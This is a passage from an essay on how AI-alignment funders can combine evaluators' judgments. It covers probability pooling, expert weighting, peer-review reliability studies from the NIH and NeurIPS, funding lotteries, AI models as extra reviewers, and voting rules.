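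The copying is hard to detect because all ten people may sincerely report the figure as their own view. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends that people name the person they rely on if they don't have time to form their own view of when advanced AI will arrive. It also recommends that anyone asking for a forecast ask how the forecaster reached it. A funder could easily add questions about both to a scoring form.

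Simulations suggest that a large group of correlated estimators can badly distort a total. *Aggregating Correlated Estimations with (Almost) no Training* (2023) combined a few independent agents with a correlated group of up to 30. Range voting, which adds up scores, was the best possible rule when all the agents were independent, but once the correlated group was large, the independent agents tended to have little or no influence on the result. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, cite an experiment in which people who saw one another's predictions gave more similar answers, which can make the group less accurate. Evaluators should therefore submit their first estimates before they discuss a proposal.

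Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that the best person to add to a panel is the one whose judgments differ most from the others', even if that person is somewhat less skilled. If one evaluator has an error variance of 1, adding a second with the same variance and an error correlation of 0.8 gives their average a variance of (1 + 1 + 1.6)/4 = 0.9. Adding a less accurate person instead, with a variance of 1.5 but independent errors, gives (1 + 1.5)/4 = 0.625. The independent person would be the worse choice only if their variance were above 2.6. A funder who fills a panel with the most admired people in one research direction is probably well short of that limit.

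In two studies, panels of AI models provided far fewer independent opinions than they had models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, treating the majority answer of 100 people as correct. In the main test, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, far from the near certainty that Condorcet's jury theorem predicts for independent voters who are each right more often than not. On the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges. Newer models have overtaken those in Kohli's panel, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar problem in ten open-weight models, which were worth 3.51 independent judges.

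Kohli's best single model also matched or beat the whole panel, scoring 84.2% to the panel's 77.7% on one set of questions. But Kohli had the answers and could identify the best model afterward. This explains the apparent conflict with Davis-Stober and colleagues, who found that a weighted average is almost always preferable to picking the best individual. A funder choosing among alignment experts doesn't have the answers and may mistake the most confident expert for the best one.

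### Two ways to pool probabilities

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) defines the two most common ways to average experts' probabilities. Linear pooling takes the ordinary weighted mean of the probabilities. Geometric (or logarithmic) pooling takes the weighted geometric mean and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose Ana gives an 80% chance that a monitoring method will catch at least nine in ten sabotage attempts by 2028 models, and Ben gives 2%. With equal weights, the linear pool is (0.80 + 0.02)/2 = 41%. The geometric pool starts with the geometric means of their probabilities, which are √(0.80 × 0.02) = 0.126 for success and √(0.20 × 0.98) = 0.443 for failure. Rescaling gives 0.126/(0.126 + 0.443), or about 22%. If success is worth 100 units of good and the funder's money could do 30 units elsewhere, the project beats the alternative under the linear pool but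 not under the geometric one.

Geometric pooling is lower here because it works on ratios, so it gives more influence to a probability close to 0 or 1. If Ben had carelessly said 0%, the geometric pool would also be 0%, whatever Ana said.

The main argument for linear pooling is that it gives the same answer however the funder divides up the possibilities. Suppose Ana's 80% splits into 72% for catching at least 99% of attempts and 8% for catching between 90% and 99%, while Ben's 2% splits into 0.2% and 1.8%. Pooling each part linearly gives 36.1% and 4.9%, which again add up to 41%. Pooling each part geometrically and adding the results gives about 15%, instead of the 22% from pooling the undivided estimates, even though neither expert has changed their mind.

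Geometric pooling has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. The funder gets the same result whether they pool the experts' opinions before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose a new experiment's result is 3.5 times as likely if the monitoring method works as if it doesn't. Ana's odds of success rise from 4 to 14 (93%), and Ben's from 1/49 to 1/14 (7%). The geometric pool of the new opinions is 50%, and updating the old pool of 22% also gives 50%. The linear pool of the new opinions is also 50%, but updating the old linear pool of 41% gives 71%. A funder who uses linear pooling could therefore make a different decision depending on whether they pool before or after updating.

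No formula has both properties, except the trivial rule of copying one expert, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains, citing O'Hagan and colleagues. The same work notes that some statisticians think it is a mistake to require either property, because a panel need not behave like a single person. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) argues that external Bayesianity is unappealing when experts begin with different assumptions, which is common in alignment. Pettigrew's *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) argues for linear pooling because, for any other pool, there is an alternative that every expert expects to be more accurate.

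Both methods can also be too cautious. If Ana and Ben each say 80%, both pools give 80%, which is reasonable if they have read the same report. But suppose they both started at 50% and each ran a separate experiment that raised their odds to 4 to 1. Together the experiments justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits this distinction to Dietrich and List, who argue for geometric pooling when experts share their information and for multiplying their probabilities when each has information of their own. The choice of formula, like the effective number of experts, therefore depends on how much of their evidence overlaps. For a close decision, the funder can calculate both pools and, if they would lead to different grants, ask the expert with the extreme probability what they know.

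### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert typically gives a low value with a 5% chance that the truth lies below it, a median, and a high value with a 5% chance that the truth lies above it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes the method's two scores, calibration and informativeness. Calibration measures how well the ranges match the facts. About 90% of the true answers should fall between the low and high values, and half should fall below the median. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving wide enough ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration is too poor can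 receive zero weight.

Suppose Ana scores 0.40 for calibration and 1.0 for informativeness, Ben 0.02 and 2.0, and Cho 0.20 and 1.8. Multiplying each person's scores gives 0.40, 0.04 and 0.36, so their weights are 50%, 5% and 45%. Ben gets little weight despite his narrow ranges because he is wrong so often. If their mean estimates for a monitoring method's detection rate are 60%, 90% and 70%, the weighted estimate is 66%, compared with 73% for a plain average.

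The method works most naturally when the test questions closely resemble the real ones. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), experts predicted future food prices, and the test questions were about past changes in food prices. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied the method to panels of AI models. The method had the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though it did not score best on every measure. Its advantage was clearest when some panel members were unreliable.

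In *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, Cooke also tested averaging the ends of the experts' ranges. Across 49 studies, this produced the most informative results but reduced their statistical accuracy. It is especially risky when experts disagree sharply. If Ana's range is 10% to 20% and Ben's is 80% to 90%, the averaged range is 45% to 55%, a confident prediction of something both consider very unlikely. However, *Forecasting* cites research in which averaging ranges improved calibration, so this method may be fine when the ranges mostly overlap.

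Alignment has few suitable questions for testing experts' accuracy. An expert's view on whether interpretability will expose deception in a superhuman system can't be scored until such a system exists, long after the grant has ended. Moral views can't be scored at all. Experts can be scored on easier questions, such as how models will do on a benchmark next year, but success on them may not carry over. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-run risks, so weighting people by their short-run scores would have done little to settle who was right about existential risk.

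The choice of test questions could also decide the result. On four AI questions from that tournament, subject experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, while superforecasters gave 9.7%. A test of only those questions would have favored the experts, although the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Luck can also strongly affect the results of a short test. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a calibration difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgments.

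A funder can test some of the judgments in a grant decision, including tractability as O'Brien and colleagues asked about it. The funder can check two years after a grant whether it brought measurable progress, and after a few dozen grants may know whose tractability estimates to trust. That record would be much less useful for deciding whose importance ratings to trust.

### What a score of 10 is worth

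Probabilities and detection rates have a natural scale, but scores from 0 to 10 don't. The plain average treats the step from 9 to 10 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, which is wrong if evaluators think the best projects are many times better than ordinary ones. If each extra point instead doubles a project's value, a score of s stands for 2^s, so a 6 is worth 64. For Theory, the scores of 1, 10 and 1 become 2, 1,024 and 2, with a mean of about 343.

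| Project | Scores (Ana, Ben, Cho) | Mean score | Mean value if s means 2^s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evaluations | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 64 |
| Interpretability | 9, 3, 3 | 5 | 176 |
| Theory | 1, 10, 1 | 4 | 343 |
| Oversight | 2, 2, 8 | 4 | 88 |

Evaluations falls from first place to last, and Theory rises from a tie for last to first, even though the evaluators' scores are the same. Theory takes first place from Evaluations even if each point multiplies the value by only 1.25 instead of doubling it.

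But the new ranking depends heavily on one person's score. Ben's 10 supplies 1,024 of Theory's total of 1,028, so averaging this way is close to choosing the area with the highest individual score. If Ben had given a 9, Theory's mean value would be 172, just below Interpretability's 176, so Theory's whole lead could be due to Ben scoring it slightly too generously.

Neither scale is correct in general. The funder has to say what the numbers mean before anyone gives a score, for example by asking how many times as much good per dollar each project would do as a familiar past grant. The evaluators' answers are then in units that make sense to average. This also shows how large a claim Ben is making, though it doesn't make that claim any more reliable.

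### Experts who do not accept one another as equals

So far the evaluators have kept their opinions and left the funder to combine them. Perhaps the evaluators should change their minds when they learn that other experts disagree. Philosophers have debated this for "epistemic peers", people who are equally likely to be right about a question.

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other $45. They have done this many times and, when they disagreed, were right about equally often. Christensen thinks both should now give the two answers roughly equal credence. In a second example, closer to grantmaking, two doctors have studied the same patient and the same literature, but one gives 65% to the first of two diagnoses and the other gives it 35%. They differ because one cares more about a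 theory's simplicity and the other about its fit with the data. The first diagnosis calls for an extremely painful treatment. Christensen argues that a doctor can't order it while admitting that the colleague's opinion is just as well supported.

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) defends a similar "equal weight view". Suppose two equally good judges watch a long series of horse races, often disagree about which horse won, and never learn the official results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right in each dispute, that judge would eventually become almost certain of being the better judge. Elga considers this absurd because the only evidence would be the disagreements themselves.

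Thomas Kelly, whom Elga quotes, disagrees with the equal weight view. He thinks that someone who has evaluated the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion, while someone who has misread it should change theirs, even if the two seem equally qualified. Weatherson (2013) also points out in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* that some philosophers reject the equal weight view, so its supporters would seem to have to become less confident in it.

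This becomes harder when experts do not accept one another as equals. Suppose one evaluator shares Buck Shlegeris's estimate of about 35% for an AI takeover and another shares Nora Belrose's estimate of around 1%. They probably also disagree about how models generalize, how fast AI will improve and which experiments are informative. Elga discusses a similar pair, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and most of the questions connected with it. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong on those questions, she doesn't expect Beth to be equally reliable on abortion, so the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion as much weight as her own. By the same reasoning, both evaluators could keep their estimates. Elga's view was meant to explain how people should respond to disagreement, but it requires little change from those who disagree most deeply.

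Christensen's approach gives the evaluators more reason to move toward each other's estimates. Christensen rejects the idea that someone becomes unreliable merely by reaching what seems to be the wrong conclusion, so each evaluator would need some other reason to discount the colleague. The 2022 tournament makes it hard to cite worse forecasting as that reason, since neither side's long-run views went with better short-run forecasts. But having no reason to think a colleague is worse is weaker evidence of equal reliability than the friends' long record of being equally good at arithmetic. Without such a record, Christensen's otherwise strong case for moving is considerably weaker.

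Kelly's view applies whether or not the experts respect each other, but it doesn't tell a funder whom to believe, because both experts will say they read the evidence correctly. The funder should check their reasoning if possible, and may then have good grounds to favor one of them. Otherwise the funder is like Elga's race judges, who have a list of disagreements but no results, and has no basis for deciding that one side made most of the mistakes.

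That gives the funder a better reason for equal weights than either expert has, provided the funder really is neutral. Elga observes that people tend to count those who share their views as peers. A funder who already favors theory will find theorists more credible, invite more of them, and then take their agreement as confirmation. The panel's errors will be highly correlated because its members seemed trustworthy for sharing the funder's views.

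The two evaluators may still accept each other as equals on narrower questions, such as whether an experiment will replicate or whether a team can hire the people it needs. They can compare track records on those questions, and averaging their answers is easy to defend. Averaging their overall scores for a project would mix those answers with their 35% and 1% estimates of the chance of takeover, on which neither accepts the other's judgment.

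## How reliably do experts pick good research?

Few alignment evaluators have a checkable track record. But science agencies and conferences have relied on expert scores for decades, and researchers have tested those scores for reliability (how much reviewers agree about the same proposal) and validity (how well scores predict the quality of the finished research). Reviewers can be reliable without being valid. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes two hypothetical committees that would always agree but choose badly, because both accept papers for having many references.

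To measure validity, researchers compare scores with a later result such as citations, and hope that the result is a fair stand-in for quality. No accepted gold standard exists, as Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, point out. Reliability is easier to measure because it takes only several scores per proposal. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals:

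r = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ² is the variance between proposals, and σ² is the variance of individual reviewers' scores for the same proposal. Averaging the scores of n reviewers divides σ² by n, which raises the reliability from r to nr/(1 + (n − 1)r). By a common rule of thumb, a reliability below 0.4 is poor, 0.6 to 0.74 is good, and 0.75 or more is excellent.

In the earlier breakdown of a rating into q + g + v + e, only q counts as signal here. An evaluator's worldview (v) lowers reliability just as a careless reading (e) does, so low reliability shows that evaluators differ but not why. For the scores that Ana, Ben and Cho gave their four projects, the standard estimate of r is zero, because the projects' averages (6, 5, 4 and 4) are closer together than disagreements that large would produce by chance. This estimate is weak evidence because it comes from only four projects and three evaluators.

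### The reviewers who did not agree at all

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and had 43 reviewers score and critique 25 real applications. Across the 83 ratings, the estimated agreement between reviewers was zero (95% confidence interval for r from 0 to 0.14). According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each reviewer applied their own standards consistently, but they had no shared way of converting the number of weaknesses into a score.

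*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) found that discussion made reviewers agree more with their own panel but not with other panels. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. A funder whose evaluators all agree after a meeting may therefore have little more than one opinion.

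Erosheva and colleagues object that all 25 applications had already won NIH funding. If every proposal is good, τ² is small and r is close to zero however skilled the reviewers are. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications of every quality, Erosheva and colleagues found a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. Reliability was nearly the same, at 0.37 and 0.64, for a set of 72 applications to another biomedical program.

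When they kept only the best-scoring two-thirds of the NIH applications, the estimate of agreement fell to exactly zero. This exaggerates the disagreement, because they selected the applications by the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which makes the average scores more alike. Different reviewers had selected the 25 applications in the study by Pier and colleagues, so the distortion there is probably smaller, but it is still large enough that "no agreement" is a poor description of grant review as a whole.

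For a funder sorting all its applications, the 0.61 figure is a fair guide, but the figure near zero is closer to what happens among the finalists. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* reports the same contrast. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a project deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

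The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. It found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. Stable differences between reviewers, such as how generously they score, accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. Another 24.1% arose because some applications divided reviewers more than others, and 55.2% remained unexplained. Correcting for generosity is easy and worth doing, but these figures suggest that it would leave most of the disagreement in place. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

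Adding reviewers would make a panel more reliable, but it would need 6 to 15 people to reach excellent reliability (0.75). At that level, the formula for n reviewers gives n = 3(1 − r)/r, where r is the reliability of a single reviewer, and earlier studies cited by Hesselberg and colleagues put r between 0.17 and 0.37. If Hazell's estimate of the number of AI safety grantmakers is right, a panel of 15 would occupy at least a quarter of them on every proposal.

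### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees to test whether they would make the same decisions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 results. The committees that year did not know that another committee was reviewing some of the same papers.

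| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (including withdrawn papers) | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Rate expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

If each committee accepted a share a of the papers at random, they would disagree on 2a(1 − a) of them, which gives the rates expected by chance. The actual committees disagreed less often than that, but their disagreement rate was as low as 23% mainly because both rejected most papers. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The 2021 rate also counts as agreements 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. Without them, it rises to 26.6%.

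In 2021, the two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. Each committee had three reviewers, so the correlation before discussion implies that a single reviewer's reliability was about 0.31, close to the 0.34 that Erosheva and colleagues found at the NIH. Because machine learning papers and medical grant applications are very different, the match suggests that a reliability of around 0.3 is fairly typical of expert review.

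Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, gave a higher estimate. After correcting for how generously each reviewer scored, they attributed half of the variance in scores to quality that all reviewers recognized and half to individual reviewers' opinions. But a single-reviewer reliability of 0.5 implies a correlation of 0.75 between averages of three reviewers' scores, and the correlation between the two committees' scores was only 0.55. The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another, which would make personal opinions look like shared recognition of quality.

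The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. They disagreed 8% less than they would have by chance, compared with 35% less for ordinary acceptance. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. Papers near the top differ little in quality, so reviewers' errors are large enough to reorder them. Reviewers are therefore least reliable when a funder wants only the two or three best projects in a field.

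The organizers later showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews and asked about the split decisions. Respondents called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of answers, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and thought the other committee had been right in only 7%. So a second panel mostly reveals noise in decisions on borderline papers, and reading the opposing reviews changed few minds about the rest. However, the organizers heard from both committees about only 18 papers.

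### Do better scores predict better research?

Li and Agha (2015) examined 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, where 0 is the best. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution so that reviewers wouldn't get credit for merely recognizing successful scientists. A score about 10 points worse was associated with roughly 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the research.

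A year later, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much gloomier conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, scores explained 0.78% of the variation in productivity. In a random pair of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

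The two analyses agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the narrower group, each extra point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations, or 96 fewer for 10 points. The average grant in Li and Agha's sample earned 291 citations, so the relationship Fang and colleagues found is, if anything, steeper than Li and Agha's. But citations varied so much between grants, with a standard deviation of 574, that a difference of 96, though clear in the average of thousands of grants, is very hard to see when comparing two.

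The narrower range of scores accounts for the rest of the difference. When scores explain only a little of the variation in results, that share is roughly proportional to the variance of the scores. The standard deviation of the scores was about 10.2 in the full sample and about 5.6 in the group that Fang and colleagues kept. The same slope would therefore explain only (5.6/10.2)², or about 30%, as much of the variation in the narrower group. Since the scores explained 0.78% of the variation in that group, they would explain about 2.6% in the full sample, which is still too little to predict results accurately.

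Fang and colleagues also suspect that part of the correlation arises because newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha largely answer that objection by comparing grants within a single year. Neither analysis can show how well reviewers reject bad proposals, since both samples contain only funded grants. Li and Agha's result is a good reason for an agency that makes thousands of awards to keep ranking applications, but a funder choosing between two finalists with scores of 8 and 12 should give the difference almost no weight.

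Unlike the NIH samples, the data from the 2014 NeurIPS conference include some rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years after the conference. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced, it was 0.22. Reviewers were somewhat better at telling poor papers from decent ones than at ranking the good ones, but they made serious mistakes, such as rejecting a paper that later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

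Reviewers' answers to a separate question on the review form, about whether a paper could have a major impact, predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better still, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and later attract more readers. All of these correlations are weak, but a funder who cares about impact should still ask about it directly instead of relying on an overall score.

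### Strict insiders and unfamiliar ideas

Reviewers may also share a prejudice, which is difficult to detect because nobody knows how good the proposals are. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) addressed this problem by assigning proposals to reviewers at random. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, some of whom had published on the disease while others had no connection with it. Each scored 15 proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring.

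Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between a proposal and an evaluator by comparing the proposal's standard medical keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant ones. That is a large effect, since the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.7 after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Evaluators were assigned at random, so the lower scores can't be explained by the closest evaluators receiving worse proposals. The researchers found little sign that these evaluators were protecting their own interests, and think that specialists notice more flaws. If only the closest evaluators had done the scoring, proposals would have moved by more than 30 places in the ranking on average.

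Very unusual ideas also lost points. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did markedly worse. In a straight-line estimate, the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. This evidence is weaker than that on distance, because nobody can assign novelty at random and the estimate used only 689 of the 2,130 scores. The researchers acknowledge that the most novel proposals may really have been worse on average.

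If reviewers do undervalue novelty, adding more reviewers won't fix that. Agencies already depart from reviewers' rankings sometimes. Fang and colleagues cite a government report finding that 13% of the NIH's main type of grant in 2003–2007 went to applications that had scored below the usual cutoff.

The effect of distance could easily distort an alignment funder's ranking. If interpretability researchers review the interpretability proposals and generalists review everything else, the medical evidence suggests that interpretability would score lower only because of who reviewed it. Alignment specialists might instead favor their own area. They choose a direction partly because they believe in it, and the specialists in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues chose which categories to rate, whereas the medical scientists had no choice about what they read. Giving every proposal the same mix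 of insiders and outsiders keeps either effect from favoring a particular direction, so a funder doesn't need to know which is stronger.

### Drawing lots

If reviewers can remove weak proposals but can't rank the good ones, the funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder picks winners from those at random. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH might do this with its top 20%. *Research Funding* also argues for such a lottery, citing the weak link between good scores and later productivity. The Transmitter's *How about adding an element of chance to grant review?* (2026) argues that a lottery above a quality threshold saves time and makes explicit the part luck has always played in funding.

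Since 2022, the British Academy has run one of the best-known trials of funding research by lottery, with grants of up to £10,000 for the humanities and social sciences. Every application that meets the quality threshold enters the draw. The Academy wanted to reduce assessors' work, because the program had far more applicants than it could fund, and to leave less room for unconscious bias. In the 2025–26 round, it made 244 awards from more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%, according to the Academy.

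Interim results from the British Academy's lottery trial are encouraging on fairness. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports that many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, and that rejected applicants found the outcome easier to accept. The British Academy's annual report (2025) also describes greater diversity among applicants' and winners' institutions. It is too early to say whether the lottery picks research as good as the old method did, because the Academy has extended the trial to 2028 to allow more analysis and will fully analyse the effects on grant outcomes only when it ends.

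Lotteries probably lower the quality of funded research somewhat. Suppose good applications are spread evenly over percentile scores from 0 (best) to 20 and the funder can pay for half of them. Choosing the best-scoring half gives an average score of 5, while drawing at random gives an average of 10. Li and Agha's adjusted estimate is about 1.6% fewer citations per extra point, so the lottery's winners would receive about 8% fewer. Less reviewing and less bias may make up for this loss, particularly for small grants, but the claim that reviewers can't tell good applications apart is slightly too strong to justify ignoring it.

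A lottery lets a funder measure the effect of the money itself, which ordinary selection hides. Winners and losers differ only by luck, so the funder can compare how they do afterward. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues made this comparison using the New Zealand Health Research Council's lottery, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. A group that small can reveal only a large effect, but a funder that held a lottery every year would build up a larger sample.

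The danger in alignment funding is that a tied average can hide disagreement between reviewers. In the invented example, Theory and Oversight both average 4 because Ben loves one and Cho loves the other. A funder who looked only at averages might enter both in a lottery. That would settle a dispute about how AI risk works by chance, when a conversation with Ben and Cho might resolve it better. A lottery makes more sense for four proposals that have nearly the same average because everyone gave them a 6 or a 7.

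### AI systems as extra reviewers

AI models can review proposals cheaply enough to supply the 6 to 15 reviews that human panels rarely can. But the formula behind those numbers assumes that reviewers make independent errors, and the models in Kohli's panel shared many of theirs. Running one model ten times would be even worse. If it gave a proposal the same score each time, it would look perfectly reliable, but its judgment might be as misguided as that of the committee that counts references.

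There is also little evidence of validity for this purpose. Kohli could check the models' answers against people's, but nobody has a set of known correct answers about whether an alignment agenda will reduce risk. A funder could run a limited test by giving models the original proposals for completed grants and comparing their scores with what the grants achieved. The grants would have to be recent, since the results of older ones may be in a model's training data.

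Models could be useful sooner for finding specific problems in papers. Some split decisions at NeurIPS in 2021 happened because one committee found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. A model that caught some of these problems would help human reviewers even if its overall scores were uninformative.

### What carries over to alignment

All this evidence comes from fields whose members broadly agree on what they want. The scientists who scored proposals at the medical school differed in expertise, but presumably they all agreed that curing endocrine disease was a good goal. Alignment evaluators disagree about which failures are likely and sometimes about which outcomes would be bad. Those disagreements add to σ², so a single alignment evaluator's reliability is probably below 0.3.

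The finding that reviewers recognize weak work probably applies in part to alignment research. Evaluators from rival directions can agree that an experiment lacks a control or that a team has never managed a project of the size it proposes, but they may disagree about whether a whole direction is weak. Ana and Cho ranked Theory last and Ben ranked it first, so a funder who used reviewers only to screen out the worst proposals could still reject the one Ben thinks is best.

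Citations are also a worse measure of success in alignment than in medicine. They record how much other researchers used a piece of work, which is related to scientific progress but not necessarily to reduced risk. Shlegeris complained that mechanistic interpretability drew people away from other work, and a direction that attracts many people will usually be cited often. Research that speeds up dangerous capabilities could be cited even more. An evaluator whose scores predicted citations perfectly might therefore direct money toward work that others consider harmful.

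Even with a better measure, alignment funders could not yet test their evaluators as Li and Agha tested the NIH's, because they have made too few grants. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. A study would need about 1,000 grants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak at the usual 5% significance level. UK AISI's Alignment Project has announced 60 grants.

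Reliability is easier to study. A funder could do what NeurIPS did in 2014 and have two independent panels review some of its proposals. Thirty proposals would be far too few to estimate what share of the projects funded by one panel the other would also fund, since even NeurIPS's 166 papers left a range of about 38% to 64%. The correlation between the two panels' scores uses more of the information. With 30 proposals, a correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.16, which is small enough to distinguish fair agreement from none.

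The funder would learn more from the experiment if evaluators gave several scores instead of one. Cortes and Lawrence recommend separate scores for clarity, rigor, significance and originality, because a single number lets each reviewer weigh these qualities differently. Two alignment panels might agree closely about rigor but hardly at all about significance. Adding reviewers would then improve the funder's estimate of a project's rigor, but the average score for significance would still mostly reflect the panel members' worldviews.

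## What do voting rules do to a sharp disagreement?

The average score for a project depends on how each evaluator uses the scale, as Ben's lone 10 for Theory showed. Most voting rules avoid that problem by ignoring the size of the scores. They use only the order in which each person ranks the projects, or whether a score clears a bar. Ana, Ben and Cho's scores give these rankings:

| Rank | Ana | Ben | Cho |
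|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interpretability (9) | Theory (10) | Oversight (8) |
| 2 | Evaluations (6) | Evaluations (6) | Evaluations (6) |
| 3 | Oversight (2) | Interpretability (3) | Interpretability (3) |
| 4 | Theory (1) | Oversight (2) | Theory (1) |

### One set of rankings, several winners

Suppose each evaluator votes for one project. Interpretability, Theory and Oversight get one vote each and Evaluations gets none, so the funder has a three-way tie among projects that most of the panel dislikes. If the evaluators instead compare the projects two at a time, Ben and Cho prefer Evaluations to Interpretability, Ana and Cho prefer it to Theory, and Ana and Ben prefer it to Oversight. Evaluations beats every rival by two votes to one, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

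Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed awarding points for each place in a ranking. With four projects, first place earns 3 points, second 2, third 1 and last 0. The Borda count gives Evaluations 6 points, Interpretability 5, Oversight 4 and Theory 3.

The panel could also vote yes or no on each project, with each member voting yes to any project they scored 5 or higher. Evaluations then passes unanimously and the other three fail by two votes to one. But the result depends on the threshold. If it is 7, each member's favorite gets one vote, Evaluations gets none and the panel funds nothing. If it is 3, Interpretability also passes unanimously.

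Some elections use a rule that eliminates the option with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers its supporters' votes to their next choice. Here that rule would eliminate Evaluations first and leave the other three tied. If the funder drew lots to decide which of them to eliminate next, Interpretability would have a two-in-three chance of winning and Oversight a one-in-three chance. Theory could not win, because Ana and Cho both rank it last.

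Most of these rules favor the shared second choice, or at least keep out the project with one passionate supporter. That is a bad outcome if Ben is right about Theory, and rankings can't help the funder tell whether he is, since his ballot would be the same if he had given it a 7. Voting protects the funder from an exaggerated 10, but it also discards the information in a sincere one. Quadratic funding is one attempt to let people show how strongly they feel. Because the rule can decide the outcome, a funder who picks the rule after seeing the scores is in effect picking the project.

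Approval voting, in which people vote for as many options as they like, has the same weakness as the movable bar, except that each voter sets the bar privately. Ana might approve only Interpretability, or Evaluations as well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) describes a lower-stakes use. Evaluators voted this way on which topics to discuss before they finalized their recommendations, and divided the money by another method.

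### When is a majority likely to be right?

Condorcet also gave the best-known argument for trusting majorities. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and voters make mistakes independently. Then the majority in a group of three or more (an odd number, to avoid ties) is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

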